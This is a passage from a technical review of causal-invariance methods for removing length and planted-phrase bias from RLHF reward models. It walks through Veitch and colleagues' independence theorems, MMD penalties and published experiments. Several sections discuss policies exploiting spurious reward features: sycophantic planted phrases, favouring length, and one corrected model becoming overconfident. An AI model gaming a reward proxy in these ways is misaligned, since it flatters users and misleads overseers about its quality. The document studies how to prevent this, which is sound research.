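The second assumption fails for a dense 100-word answer, which can't be shortened without losing facts. The third fails when answers of the same length differ in tone or formatting. If the reward includes a bonus for length, the bonus also cancels within a pair of equal length, so training on such pairs can improve how the model scores content without directly reducing the bonus.

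Padding an answer is easier than cutting it, because an editor can restate a fact without losing it. Reliable ties for length will therefore consist mostly of short answers and their padded copies. Reber and colleagues point out that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. A model that gives a short answer and its padded copy the same reward may therefore still give a long answer and its shortened version different rewards, as it should if the shortening removed useful facts.

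## Independence conditions that follow from invariance

Length is so hard to edit cleanly that developers usually can't check invariance to it directly. They can check something weaker. Every counterfactually invariant reward must satisfy certain statistical independences in ordinary data, and a developer who has measured Z can test for them or penalize departures from them. Which independence applies depends on how Z and the label came to be associated. In their Theorem 3.2, Veitch and colleagues give the condition for an invariant predictor f in three situations:

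| How the data arose | What every invariant f satisfies |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f is independent of Z given the label |
| The text causes the label, and Z and the label may share a confounder but there is no selection | f is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label, selection but no confounder links Z to the label, and the association is purely spurious | f is independent of Z given the label |

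The marginal penalty targets plain independence. The conditional penalty targets independence given the label, which means independence among records with the same label, for instance among chosen responses only.

### Deriving the conditions from the graphs

An invariant f depends only on the part of the text that Z does not affect. If that part is independent of Z, then so is f. The proof therefore consists of checking whether any path between the unaffected part and Z in the causal graph carries an association.

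A path carries an association through a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) unless we hold B fixed. A common effect (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless we hold fixed B or something B causes. For example, if answers can win by being accurate or by being long, the inaccurate answers among the winners will mostly be long, even if accuracy and length are unrelated overall.

*The label causes the text.* A film critic decides on a star rating L and then writes a review. Z is the film's genre, and fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. The path is

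unaffected part ← L ← type of fan → Z.

The words of praise in a review are associated with genre, Z, through an open path that includes the rating, L. Holding the rating fixed blocks this path. A second path, through the words that rating and genre both affect, is already blocked because those words are a common effect. An invariant f is therefore independent of Z given L. The same argument works if selection links L and Z.

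*The text causes the label, with a confounder.* Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily:

unaffected part → L ← product type → Z.

Here the label is a common effect on the path between f and Z, so the path is blocked and f is independent of Z. Conditioning on the label would open the path, so a penalty on dependence between f and Z given the label is wrong for these data.

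*The text causes the label, with selection.* Suppose a site publishes a review or not depending on its votes and its sentiment. Let S stand for publication:

unaffected part → L → S ← Z.

Analyzing only the published reviews holds S fixed, which opens the path, so f need not be independent of Z. Also holding L fixed blocks that path but could open another, from the part of the text that Z does not affect, through L, to content that Z does affect. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the association is *purely spurious*, meaning that once the unaffected part and Z are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

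These conditions have other names in fairness research. When Z is a protected attribute such as race, counterfactual invariance is called counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced. Independence of f and Z is called demographic parity, and independence given the label is called equalized odds. These last two generally cannot both hold, and a causal graph is one way to choose between them.

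Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add a condition for data in which records were selected on the inputs before being labeled. The condition is calibration, meaning that the label is independent of Z given f. They also built three biased versions of an income dataset with a simulated protected attribute, and their counterfactually fair predictor would have looked biased if tested against the wrong condition. Where the attribute distorted the labels, the predictor had a demographic parity gap of almost zero but an equalized odds gap of 0.09. Where records were selected by label and attribute, the demographic parity gap was 0.13 and the equalized odds gap was almost zero.

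### Which condition fits preference data

Annotators read the responses before they choose, so in ordinary preference data the text causes the label. The right condition then depends on why longer answers win:

| Why longer answers win | What an invariant reward satisfies |
|---|---|
| A longer word target leads to more content | Independence of Z |
| Annotators like length | Independence of Z |
| Longer answers are more prominent on the screen, and annotators favor prominent answers | Independence of Z |
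| The dataset keeps comparisons according to the label and length | Independence of Z given the label, if purely spurious |
| Stronger models write longer and more accurate answers | Neither, in general |

Annotators' preference for length matches what Anthis and Veitch call measurement error. Their example is a tool that predicts whether people will commit crimes, trained on data in which race affects whether police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. If length takes the place of race, and choosing a response takes the place of reporting a crime, the result is the graph that Wang and colleagues draw, with an arrow from Z to the label. They derive plain independence, which is the right condition for that graph. They also test a conditional variant, but they justify it on practical grounds rather than with a different graph, arguing that developers care mostly about a model's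 ability to generate chosen responses.

Selection is the main reason to prefer the conditional penalty for natural preference data. When an AI judge that favors long answers filters the comparisons, as in the earlier example, long answers win more of the remaining comparisons. Winning answers are mostly good, so even a reward that measures only quality is higher on average for long answers. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) proves the general point for fairness, that counterfactually fair predictors need not satisfy demographic parity after selection.

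Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is safe in every case, even with only one spurious attribute. They also give a test that distinguishes the cases when data come from several environments. If the label is independent of the environment given Z, the association between Z and the label comes from selection. If not, but the text is independent of the environment given Z and the label, the label causes Z. If neither condition holds, there is a confounder. The test requires content to have the same distribution in every environment, which is seldom true of preference datasets collected from different prompts, so in practice the developer has to know how the data were collected.

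### A planted prefix

In one kind of preference data, the label is a cause of Z. For their sycophancy experiment, Wang and colleagues took pairs that were already labeled and added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of them and to the rejected response in the rest.

In 100 such pairs, 100 responses have the prefix, and 80 of those are chosen. The other 100 responses lack it, and 20 of those are chosen. Now take a perfect reward that gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one, and ignores the prefix:

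| | With prefix | Without prefix |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chosen responses | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected responses | 0 | 0 |

The marginal penalty compares 0.8 with 0.2 and so penalizes the perfect reward, while the conditional penalty compares 1 with 1 and 0 with 0 and does not. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' analysis, in which the conditional constraint is the right one whenever the label causes the attribute. The graph from which Wang and colleagues derive the marginal penalty therefore does not describe their own sycophancy data, so it is unsurprising that the conditional variant reduced sycophancy much more in that experiment.

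The marginal penalty could even create a new bias here. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.6 from every response with the prefix. Responses with and without the prefix now both average 0.2, and the model still ranks every pair correctly. But the reward is no longer invariant, because adding the prefix to a response lowers its reward by 0.6. A penalty on averages alone would be lower for this reward than for the perfect one, though maximum mean discrepancy would still show a difference because it compares whole distributions.

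More recent work by Yang and colleagues has the same mismatch. They state invariance as plain independence between the reward and the non-causal factors, and they test their method on a prefix planted in the same 80/20 proportions. Their model splits its representation of a response into a causal part, which the reward can use, and a non-causal part. An adversary tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes whatever helps it. The prefix alone identifies the chosen response in 80% of pairs, so the adversary would push information about the prefix out of the non-causal part, where it belongs. Another term in the objective requires the two parts together to retain the original information, which could push the prefix into the causal part. A third term counteracts this by compressing the causal part. Yang and colleagues did find less sycophancy with their method,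 and the compression may explain much of the reduction, but the independence condition doesn't explain it.

### When the prompt drives both length and content

All three cases of the theorem assume that no common cause links Z to the unaffected part of the text. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their paper and say that where it fails, their procedure throws away more information than it needs to. In preference data it fails routinely, because the prompt affects both the length of an answer and what the answer is about:

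unaffected part ← prompt → length.

Neither penalty blocks this path. Every prompt contributes one chosen and one rejected response, so the prompt still varies among responses with the same label.

Suppose a reward gives one point per correct fact. Answers to broad questions are long and earn 2 to 5 points, while answers to narrow questions are short and earn 0 or 1. Long answers have higher rewards, although padding an answer would not change its reward. The model can remove part of this difference by subtracting a constant from the reward on every broad question, which leaves comparisons between answers to the same question unchanged. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread, so to make the two distributions match, the model has to shrink the real differences in quality between answers to broad questions or exaggerate those between answers to narrow ones.

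The same common cause can also hide a bias. Suppose half the prompts get answers of 300 and 400 words and the other half get answers of 50 and 100 words. A reward that gives 1 to the longer answer in each pair and 0 to the shorter one depends only on length. But if the developer divides answers into those above and below 200 words, both groups have the same distribution of rewards, so the marginal penalty is zero. The conditional penalty is also zero if longer answers are preferred equally often for both kinds of prompt. Narrower bins would detect this bias, but a milder form of the problem remains whenever most of the variation in length is between prompts.

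Prompts can also determine how valuable length is. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes ask explicitly for longer and more detailed answers. Some evidence suggests that corrections for length do harm on such prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Bu and colleagues with two other corrections, one that balances the data by length and one that gives the reward model a separate output for length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response. Prompts may even determine what annotators are asked to judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that in the original Anthropic-HH data, annotators judged every pair in one subset for helpfulness and every pair in the other for harmlessness, so prompt type and annotator objective are perfectly correlated.

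In theory, the remedy is to hold the prompt fixed. Fawkes and Evans prove a more general version of the theorem, in which an invariant f is independent of Z given any set of variables that removes confounding between Z and f. If the prompt is the only common cause, f is independent of Z given the prompt. Kaur and colleagues similarly show that when content differs between environments, only conditions that hold the environment fixed remain valid. They tested this on photographs of toys in which the lighting depended on the type of toy, and each environment contained different toys. Accuracy in a new environment was 79.7% with a penalty that held only the label fixed, and 85.4% with one that held both the label and the environment fixed. On images of digits, where content did not differ between environments, the two penalties gave accuracies of 69.7% and 70.4%.

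A preference dataset usually has only two responses per prompt, too few to estimate a distribution of rewards for each prompt. A developer can instead group similar prompts or compare the responses within each pair. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They define the unwanted feature as a property of the pair, such as which response is longer, and train a second network to predict it from the reward model's internal representations of both responses. They then train the reward model to make that prediction uninformative. Because both responses answer the same prompt, differences in length between prompts don't affect the comparison.

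The stated goal is for the predicted winner to carry no information about the unwanted feature. With the planted prefix, that goal would penalize a perfect reward, because the response it predicts to win has the prefix 80% of the time. However, the algorithm always lists the chosen response before the rejected one. This effectively holds the label fixed, so a model whose representations contained only the perfect rewards would incur no penalty. The algorithm is therefore closer to the conditional independence condition than the stated goal is.

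Comparing responses within pairs doesn't remove common causes that differ between the two responses, such as the strength of the model that wrote each one. In the imaginary dataset of accurate and inaccurate answers, the ideal reward averages about 0.9 more for long answers than for short ones. A gap of 0.35 remains both among chosen answers and among rejected answers, because annotators sometimes choose the inaccurate answer. The conditional penalty does less damage here than the marginal one, but both penalize the ideal reward.

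*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar situation. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of an answer. Preference depends only on quality, but the ideal reward is again correlated with length.

Calibration does hold in both examples. In the imaginary dataset, annotators choose the accurate answer 90% of the time whatever its length, so once the ideal reward is known, length doesn't help predict the label. But calibration is of little use as a penalty when the network estimates accuracy imperfectly, because a model that predicts labels as well as possible from that estimate and length is also calibrated, even though it relies on length.

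### Why satisfying the condition is not enough

Satisfying the right independence condition is necessary for a reward to be invariant, but not sufficient, for two reasons given by Veitch and colleagues. First, independence concerns only distributions, while invariance concerns what would happen to each individual text. Second, a reward can be independent of Z and still depend on it causally if the data lack some values of Z, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text, as in the prompt example above.

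Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions by themselves put no limit on how often a binary prediction would change if an attribute such as length changed. If a reward model passes half the long answers and half the short ones, a change in length could still reverse every verdict, as in their coin-flip example. If it passes 90% of each group instead, a change in length could reverse at most 20% of verdicts, but only because so few answers fail.

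Anthis and Veitch seem to contradict this, since they describe counterfactual fairness as *equivalent* to demographic parity under measurement error, and to equalized odds under selection on the label. But they also assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) objects to claims of equivalence in general. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity but ignores counterfactual assumptions, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and in which the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

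Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about natural processes, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is much less reasonable for a reward model trained with an independence penalty, because training favors any reward with a low penalty, including rewards in which effects cancel. For example, the reward that subtracts 0.6 for a prefix has a direct effect that exactly offsets an association in the data. A low penalty on held-out data is therefore weak evidence of invariance, and a developer should also test the reward on edited responses wherever reliable edits are possible.

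### What invariance implies for new data

Invariance is also supposed to help a model predict labels when the spurious association changes. Veitch and colleagues consider training and target distributions that are *causally compatible*, meaning that they share the same causal graph and label proportions and differ only in how a confounder is distributed or how records were selected. Preference data easily meets the requirement on label proportions, because every pair has one chosen and one rejected response.

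Theorem 4.2 says that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant predictor on the target. It requires one of three premises:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the unaffected part and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

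Under squared error or log loss, the best invariant predictor is the average label given the unaffected part of the text. This average is the same in both distributions. If the label causes the text, the distribution of the unaffected part given the label and the proportions of labels both stay the same, so by Bayes' rule the average does too. The argument for selection is essentially the same. With a confounder, additivity means the confounder only adds a constant to the average, and this constant must be the same in both distributions because the overall proportions of labels are the same.

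The Bradley–Terry model does not satisfy additivity. Suppose annotators choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. On a second website, the screen layout favors one of the two answers by one unit of reward, at random and regardless of accuracy. Annotators there choose the accurate answer about 86% of the time, and the best invariant reward gap is about 1.9. The layout's effect does not average out because the logistic curve is not a straight line. In this example, the ranking of answers stays the same and only the scale changes. Still, the guarantee for confounded data does not strictly apply to standard reward models.

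The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other, while Theorem 4.4 also compares them with all other predictors. If the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data satisfy overlap, then the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss over all causally compatible targets. Overlap means that no value of Z occurs with only one label. This is usually true for length, since both long and short answers sometimes lose. Intuitively, a predictor that gains from using Z when long answers tend to win will be hurt by using it when short answers tend to win, and there is always a causally compatible target where they do.

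The result fails without a purely spurious association. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the text is a single digit that equals 1 only when the label and Z are both 1. A 1 therefore means that the label is 1 in every environment. But Z affects the digit, so an invariant predictor cannot use it and must make the same prediction for every input. The cold kitchen in the earlier bread example is a more realistic case.

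The guarantees are also weaker when the annotators themselves are biased. Anthis and Veitch prove that under either kind of selection (with unchanged label proportions if selection depends on the label), the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor on unbiased data. They have no such theorem for measurement error, because the training data contain only the distorted labels. In their income experiment with distorted labels, accuracy on unbiased data was 80.3% for an ordinary predictor, 82.0% for the fair one, and 86.7% for a predictor trained on unbiased data. The fair predictor therefore recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the biased labels.

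### The text-classification experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested their theory in 2021 on BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. In one experiment, they assigned a random Z to each of 100,000 clothing reviews and marked it by altering common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy" depending on Z. They kept a subset in which Z matched the review's rating, positive or negative, only 30% of the time. Ratings cause the text of reviews, so the conditional penalty is the right one. Because the marks were artificial, the researchers could swap them and count how often the predicted rating flipped. This happened for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and for 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty, which also reduced accuracy when it was strong enough to help.

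They also tested models on unaltered reviews, with sentiment as Z, by swapping positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict whether a product was in the clothing category, which is a cause of the text. The conditional penalty made these predictions less sensitive to the swaps, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did. The other task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, which is an effect of the text, and here the marginal penalty reduced sensitivity. When the researchers changed the strength of the spurious association, the penalty that matched the task's causal direction gave the most robust accuracy on both tasks, though it lost some accuracy on data like the training set. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance once the association had shifted far enough.

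The helpfulness task is probably the most relevant to reward models. The researchers created an association between sentiment and helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. Sentiment therefore affected the label directly, much as length does when annotators like long answers. The result gives some support for using the marginal penalty against that kind of bias, although each review had its own label and there was no prompt to act as a common cause.

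A mismatched penalty can still improve accuracy. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment with toys, training without a penalty gave 65.5% accuracy in the new environment. The marginal penalty, which was wrong for those data, raised it to 72.7%, and the correct penalty raised it to 85.4%. An improvement over no penalty therefore doesn't show that a developer has chosen the right penalty.

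## Penalties based on maximum mean discrepancy

To train a reward model toward an independence condition, a developer needs a number that is zero when the condition holds and grows as the rewards depart from it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, such as the rewards of long and short answers. Comparing only the average rewards would miss cases where the averages match but the spreads are very different. A developer can compute MMD and its gradient from samples, and so can add it directly to the training objective.

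### Comparing two sets of rewards

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest gap that any function f from a chosen class can produce between its averages under two distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = largest value of (average of f under P − average of f under Q).

The class has to be rich enough that the gap is zero only when P and Q are identical, but small enough that f can't separate two samples just by fitting individual points. Gretton and colleagues use smooth functions built from a *kernel*, a measure k(a, b) of how similar two values are. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²/(2w²)) equals 1 when a = b and falls toward 0 as the values move apart, at a rate set by the width w.

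With these functions, nobody has to search for the best f, because the squared MMD has a closed form:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. It is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them.

To estimate it, a program replaces each expectation with an average over the sample. Suppose one length bin contains the rewards 0 and 1, another contains 1 and 2, and the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2):

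| Comparison | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within {0, 1} | 1, 1, 0.607, 0.607 | 0.803 |
| Within {1, 2} | 1, 1, 0.607, 0.607 | 0.803 |
| Between the bins | 0.607, 0.135, 1, 0.607 | 0.587 |

The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587, or about 0.432. Training can lower it by raising the rewards in the first bin or lowering those in the second.

This estimate is biased upward because it includes the similarity of each reward to itself, which is always 1. Leaving those terms out gives an unbiased estimate, which is only 0.039 in this example. The unbiased estimate is right on average, but it can be negative. For two bins that both contain the rewards {0, 1}, it is −0.393, while the biased estimate is 0.

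The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD detects. With the kernel k(a, b) = ab, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the two means. A polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but a very wide Gaussian kernel in practice comes close to comparing only the means. With a width of 10, the example above gives 0.0099, almost exactly the squared difference in means divided by 100. Veitch and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 in their text-classification experiments and applied it to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

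### The binned penalty

If Z has two values, such as a phrase being present or absent, one MMD is enough. Length has many values, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into M bins by length and add up the MMDs between bins:

loss = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′), summed over all pairs of bins m and m′,

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. The program estimates the penalty anew on each minibatch, the small random portion of the data used for one training step:

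1. The reward model scores every response in the minibatch, chosen and rejected alike.
2. The program sorts these scores into bins by the length of the response.
3. It computes the MMD for every pair of bins and adds up the results.
4. It multiplies the sum by λ, adds the preference loss and updates the network.

This is the marginal penalty. For the conditional penalty, the program carries out steps 2 and 3 separately for chosen and rejected responses.

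Choosing the number of bins is a trade-off. With a few wide bins, the penalty doesn't cover differences within a bin, so a model could still favor a 190-word response over a 110-word one if both fall in the same bin. With many narrow bins, each contains few responses. In their length experiment, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins with batches of 128 comparisons, or 256 responses. Each bin therefore held about 26 responses on average with 10 bins, and 8 or 9 with 30.

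Small bins make the biased estimate unreliable. Suppose the rewards in two bins follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, and the kernel is the one in the worked example. The true MMD is zero, but with 8 or 9 responses per bin the biased estimate averages about 0.10. For comparison, a difference of one standard deviation between the bins has a true squared MMD of only 0.18. The model can reduce the 0.10 only by making all its rewards more alike, which has nothing to do with length. The number of pairs of bins also rises from 45 with 10 bins to 435 with 30, so the same λ imposes a heavier penalty with more bins.

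### Penalizing the representation or the reward

In their derivation, Wang and colleagues apply the penalty to f(x, y), the network's internal representation of a prompt and response. In their final training objective, they instead apply it to r(x, y), the single number the network computes from that representation.

The penalty on the representation is stricter than the penalty on the reward. If the representation has the same distribution in every length bin, so does anything computed from it, including the reward. The converse is false, because a network can store length in a part of the representation that its output layer ignores. Such a network would incur a penalty on its representation but not on its reward.

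Penalizing the representation is stricter, but it has drawbacks. A model whose representation contains no trace of length can't detect whether an answer keeps to a 50-word limit. Distributions of representations are also much harder to compare from small samples, since each representation in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the kind used in these experiments, consists of 4,096 numbers. The reward is a single number, so its distribution is easier to estimate, but a model can also satisfy a penalty on it more easily, through two effects that cancel.

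Wang and colleagues also give a version for direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The preference loss uses DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and the penalty compares the distribution of the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) across bins:

loss = DPO loss + λ · Σ MMD(distribution of π/π_ref in bin m, distribution of π/π_ref in bin m′).

The penalty uses the ratio itself, without the logarithm. Penalizing either one has the same goal, because the ratios have the same distribution in two bins exactly when their logarithms do, but the two penalties behave differently in training. Log ratios of 1, 5 and 10 correspond to ratios of about 3, 148 and 22,026, and a kernel of moderate width would treat ratios that far apart as completely dissimilar. A penalty on the log ratio would be closer to the penalty on an ordinary reward.

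The DPO version does remove one way to change the penalty without changing the policy. An ordinary reward model can do this by adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt. In DPO, probabilities sum to one, so the average ratio under the reference model must be 1 for every prompt, and the model can't shift all the ratios for a prompt together. Wang and colleagues report no experiments with this version. All their results come from reward models and from policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

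### Results on length

Wang and colleagues ran their length experiment on the Alpaca preference data. They first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained reward models and policies from the resulting model. They produced 60 policies with the conditional penalty by varying the number of bins, λ and the strength of the KL term. As a baseline, they trained 56 policies on an ordinary reward model, varying the KL term, the learning rate and an explicit deduction for length.

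They scored each policy against the starting model as 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. They call this a win rate, but a policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70. Policies trained with either MMD penalty had a better smoothed curve of scores than the baseline, and their best trade-offs were also better. This is decent evidence that the penalty can be more useful than a plain deduction for length. It doesn't show that the reward is invariant to length, because a policy can win more often for other reasons.

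A second test examined the reward models directly. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward and computed the average length at each rank. With a larger λ, shorter responses ranked higher. Each ranking covers responses to a single prompt, so differences in length between prompts can't explain this result. But the ranking alone doesn't show whether a model has stopped favoring length or begun to favor brevity. Scoring each answer alongside a padded copy would have been more informative.

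Neither test would reveal whether the policy had found some other feature to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, used a simpler correction, training a small Llama model with a reward that deducted a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. An MMD penalty works differently and may not have this side effect, but a developer would need to measure more than length to find out. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

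Yang and colleagues later compared the MMD penalty with ODIN and their own factored model on mathematical problems, where the chosen solution in each pair is correct and the rejected one is wrong. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length and uses only the quality output to train the policy. The factored model bases the reward only on the causal part of its representation and uses an adversary to remove information about preferences from the non-causal part.

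All the models in this comparison started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct solution got the higher reward:

| Reward model | Test data like the training data | Other math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% |
| Factored model | 70.1% | 85.6% |

To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues divided the correct solutions into groups by length, averaged the normalized reward in each group and took the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.03 for the factored model. The ordinary model's rewards also varied considerably with length. The standard models in the comparison tended to give lower rewards to long solutions, the opposite of the usual bias.

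This measure suits mathematics better than open-ended writing, because every solution it covers is correct and so arguably deserves the same reward. It still compares solutions to different problems, so a model that gives lower rewards on hard problems would look sensitive to length even if padding didn't change its rewards. That variation wouldn't affect the policy. The MMD penalty improved accuracy only modestly over the ordinary model, by 1.4 points on familiar data and 0.6 on the other benchmarks.

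The adversary seems to account for most of the factored model's advantage on length. When Yang and colleagues removed the adversary, length sensitivity rose from 0.03 to 0.13, higher than with the MMD penalty.

### Results on a planted phrase

Wang and colleagues' most striking numbers come from the sycophancy experiment, in which they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. The dataset had only 1,727 examples, so they added Anthropic-HH data when training the starting model. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt from the final policies and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The averages over three training runs were:

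| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty did best, as expected when the label determines where the phrase goes. But the measure makes it hard to tell how much the policies changed. If a policy is equally likely to use the phrase on every prompt, a score of 92.67% means that about 99.8% of its responses contain the phrase, and a score of 19.78% means that about 96.8% do. But the conditional policy, which scored 19.78%, might instead always use the phrase on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. Its actual rate of use could be anywhere from about 20% to 98%.

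Zero is also the wrong target. By the closed form for the best policy, a reward that ignores the phrase leaves the odds of using it the same as in the starting model. Wang and colleagues trained the starting model on chosen responses, so it already used the phrase by default. A policy that used it in 80% of responses to every prompt, matching the chosen responses, would score almost exactly 0% on this measure.

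With the marginal penalty, a low score could even result from the new bias described earlier, in which the reward model subtracts 0.6 whenever the phrase appears. With the kernel from the worked example, the squared MMD between responses with and without the phrase is 0.28 for the perfect reward and 0.01 for this altered one. A policy trained on the altered reward would learn to avoid the phrase and so score well in this experiment.

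Two other groups have since tested the method with planted phrases. Yang and colleagues planted "Sure, here is the response:" in the Anthropic-HH training data in the same proportions, and in 30% of both chosen and rejected responses in the test data. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 70.6% without the phrase and 59.2% with it. The MMD penalty raised accuracy to 67.1%, recovering about 70% of the loss, while ODIN reached 66.7% and the factored model 70.6%. On other dialogue benchmarks, accuracy was 53.9% for the ordinary model, 57.9% for the MMD penalty and 61.2% for the factored model.

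An ablation gives some detail on why the factored model resists planted phrases. Removing the adversary reduced the model's accuracy on the familiar data from 70.6% to 67.3%. Removing compression from both parts of the representation reduced it to 46.0%, but removing it from only the causal part left accuracy at 70.1%. Compression is therefore essential, but the model's resistance to the phrase does not come from compressing the causal part alone.

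Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ran a harder test. Their data included prompts in which the user's guess was wrong, and they varied how often the phrase accompanied the preferred response at test time. They used small networks on top of BERT and averaged the results over eight runs. In the worst test condition, the ordinary model's accuracy was 47%. Wang and colleagues' penalty raised it to 54%, only slightly better than the 49% for random rewards.

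Ng and colleagues' own method reached 63%. It learns two sets of variables from the text, uses a kernel measure of dependence to make one set independent of the spurious feature, and trains the reward model only on that set. It therefore constrains the representation rather than the reward.

Both groups were comparing the penalty against their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully. Independent replication has also been difficult. Li and colleagues left Wang and colleagues' method out of their sycophancy comparison because its code was not public.

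### Results on features of the prompt

In Wang and colleagues' other two experiments, the spurious feature is mainly a property of the prompt, so both responses in a pair fall into the same bin, which changes what the penalty can do.

*Concepts in reviews.* The researchers turned reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon into preference data. The prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, the chosen response is the correct label and the rejected response is the wrong one. They then filtered the training data so that every positive review was linked to one concept. On Yelp, for example, all positive reviews mentioned food.

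They measured accuracy on reviews with and without a given concept. They also used a bias score that is positive when a model tends to answer "positive" if the concept is present, negative when it tends to answer "negative", and zero when there is no such tendency. Averaged over the three concepts in each dataset, and ignoring the sign of the bias, their results were:

| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with the concept | Size of bias |
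|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Marginal penalty | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional penalty | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Marginal penalty | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional penalty | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon | Ordinary | 59.5% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Marginal penalty | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
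| Amazon | Conditional penalty | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias on every dataset, and the conditional penalty reduced it more. On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy by about 14 points on reviews without the concept and 16 points on reviews with it. The bias score should be interpreted alongside accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has no concept bias. In a similar experiment by Ng and colleagues, random rewards had the lowest bias.

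The gains on Yelp are hard to attribute to the concept alone. Accuracy rose by almost 30 points, about as much on reviews that lacked the concept as on those that had it. The ordinary model's bias was also larger for price (18.9) than for food (7.3), although food was the concept linked to positive reviews. The penalty may have made training more stable in general, or the baseline may have trained badly.

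There is another reason to doubt that the marginal penalty worked as intended. A reward that relies entirely on the concept could give 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative" for every food review, and do the reverse for all other reviews. Each review would then contribute one reward of 1 and one of 0, whatever its concept, so the distribution of rewards would be the same in every bin and a marginal penalty on the reward would be zero. The conditional penalty can detect the problem only if some food reviews are negative, because their chosen label gets 0. If the marginal penalty did reduce reliance on the concept, it probably did so through the representation or some side effect on training.

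Ng and colleagues' version of the experiment, an even clearer case, used Amazon shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned color and negative reviews mentioned size. A reward that relies entirely on the concept gives 1 to every chosen label and 0 to every rejected one, so both penalties on the reward are zero. In the worst test condition, accuracy was 31% for the ordinary model and 34% with the penalty, both below the 49% for random rewards. Their own method reached only 60%, which is unsurprising when the training data contain so little that separates concept from sentiment.

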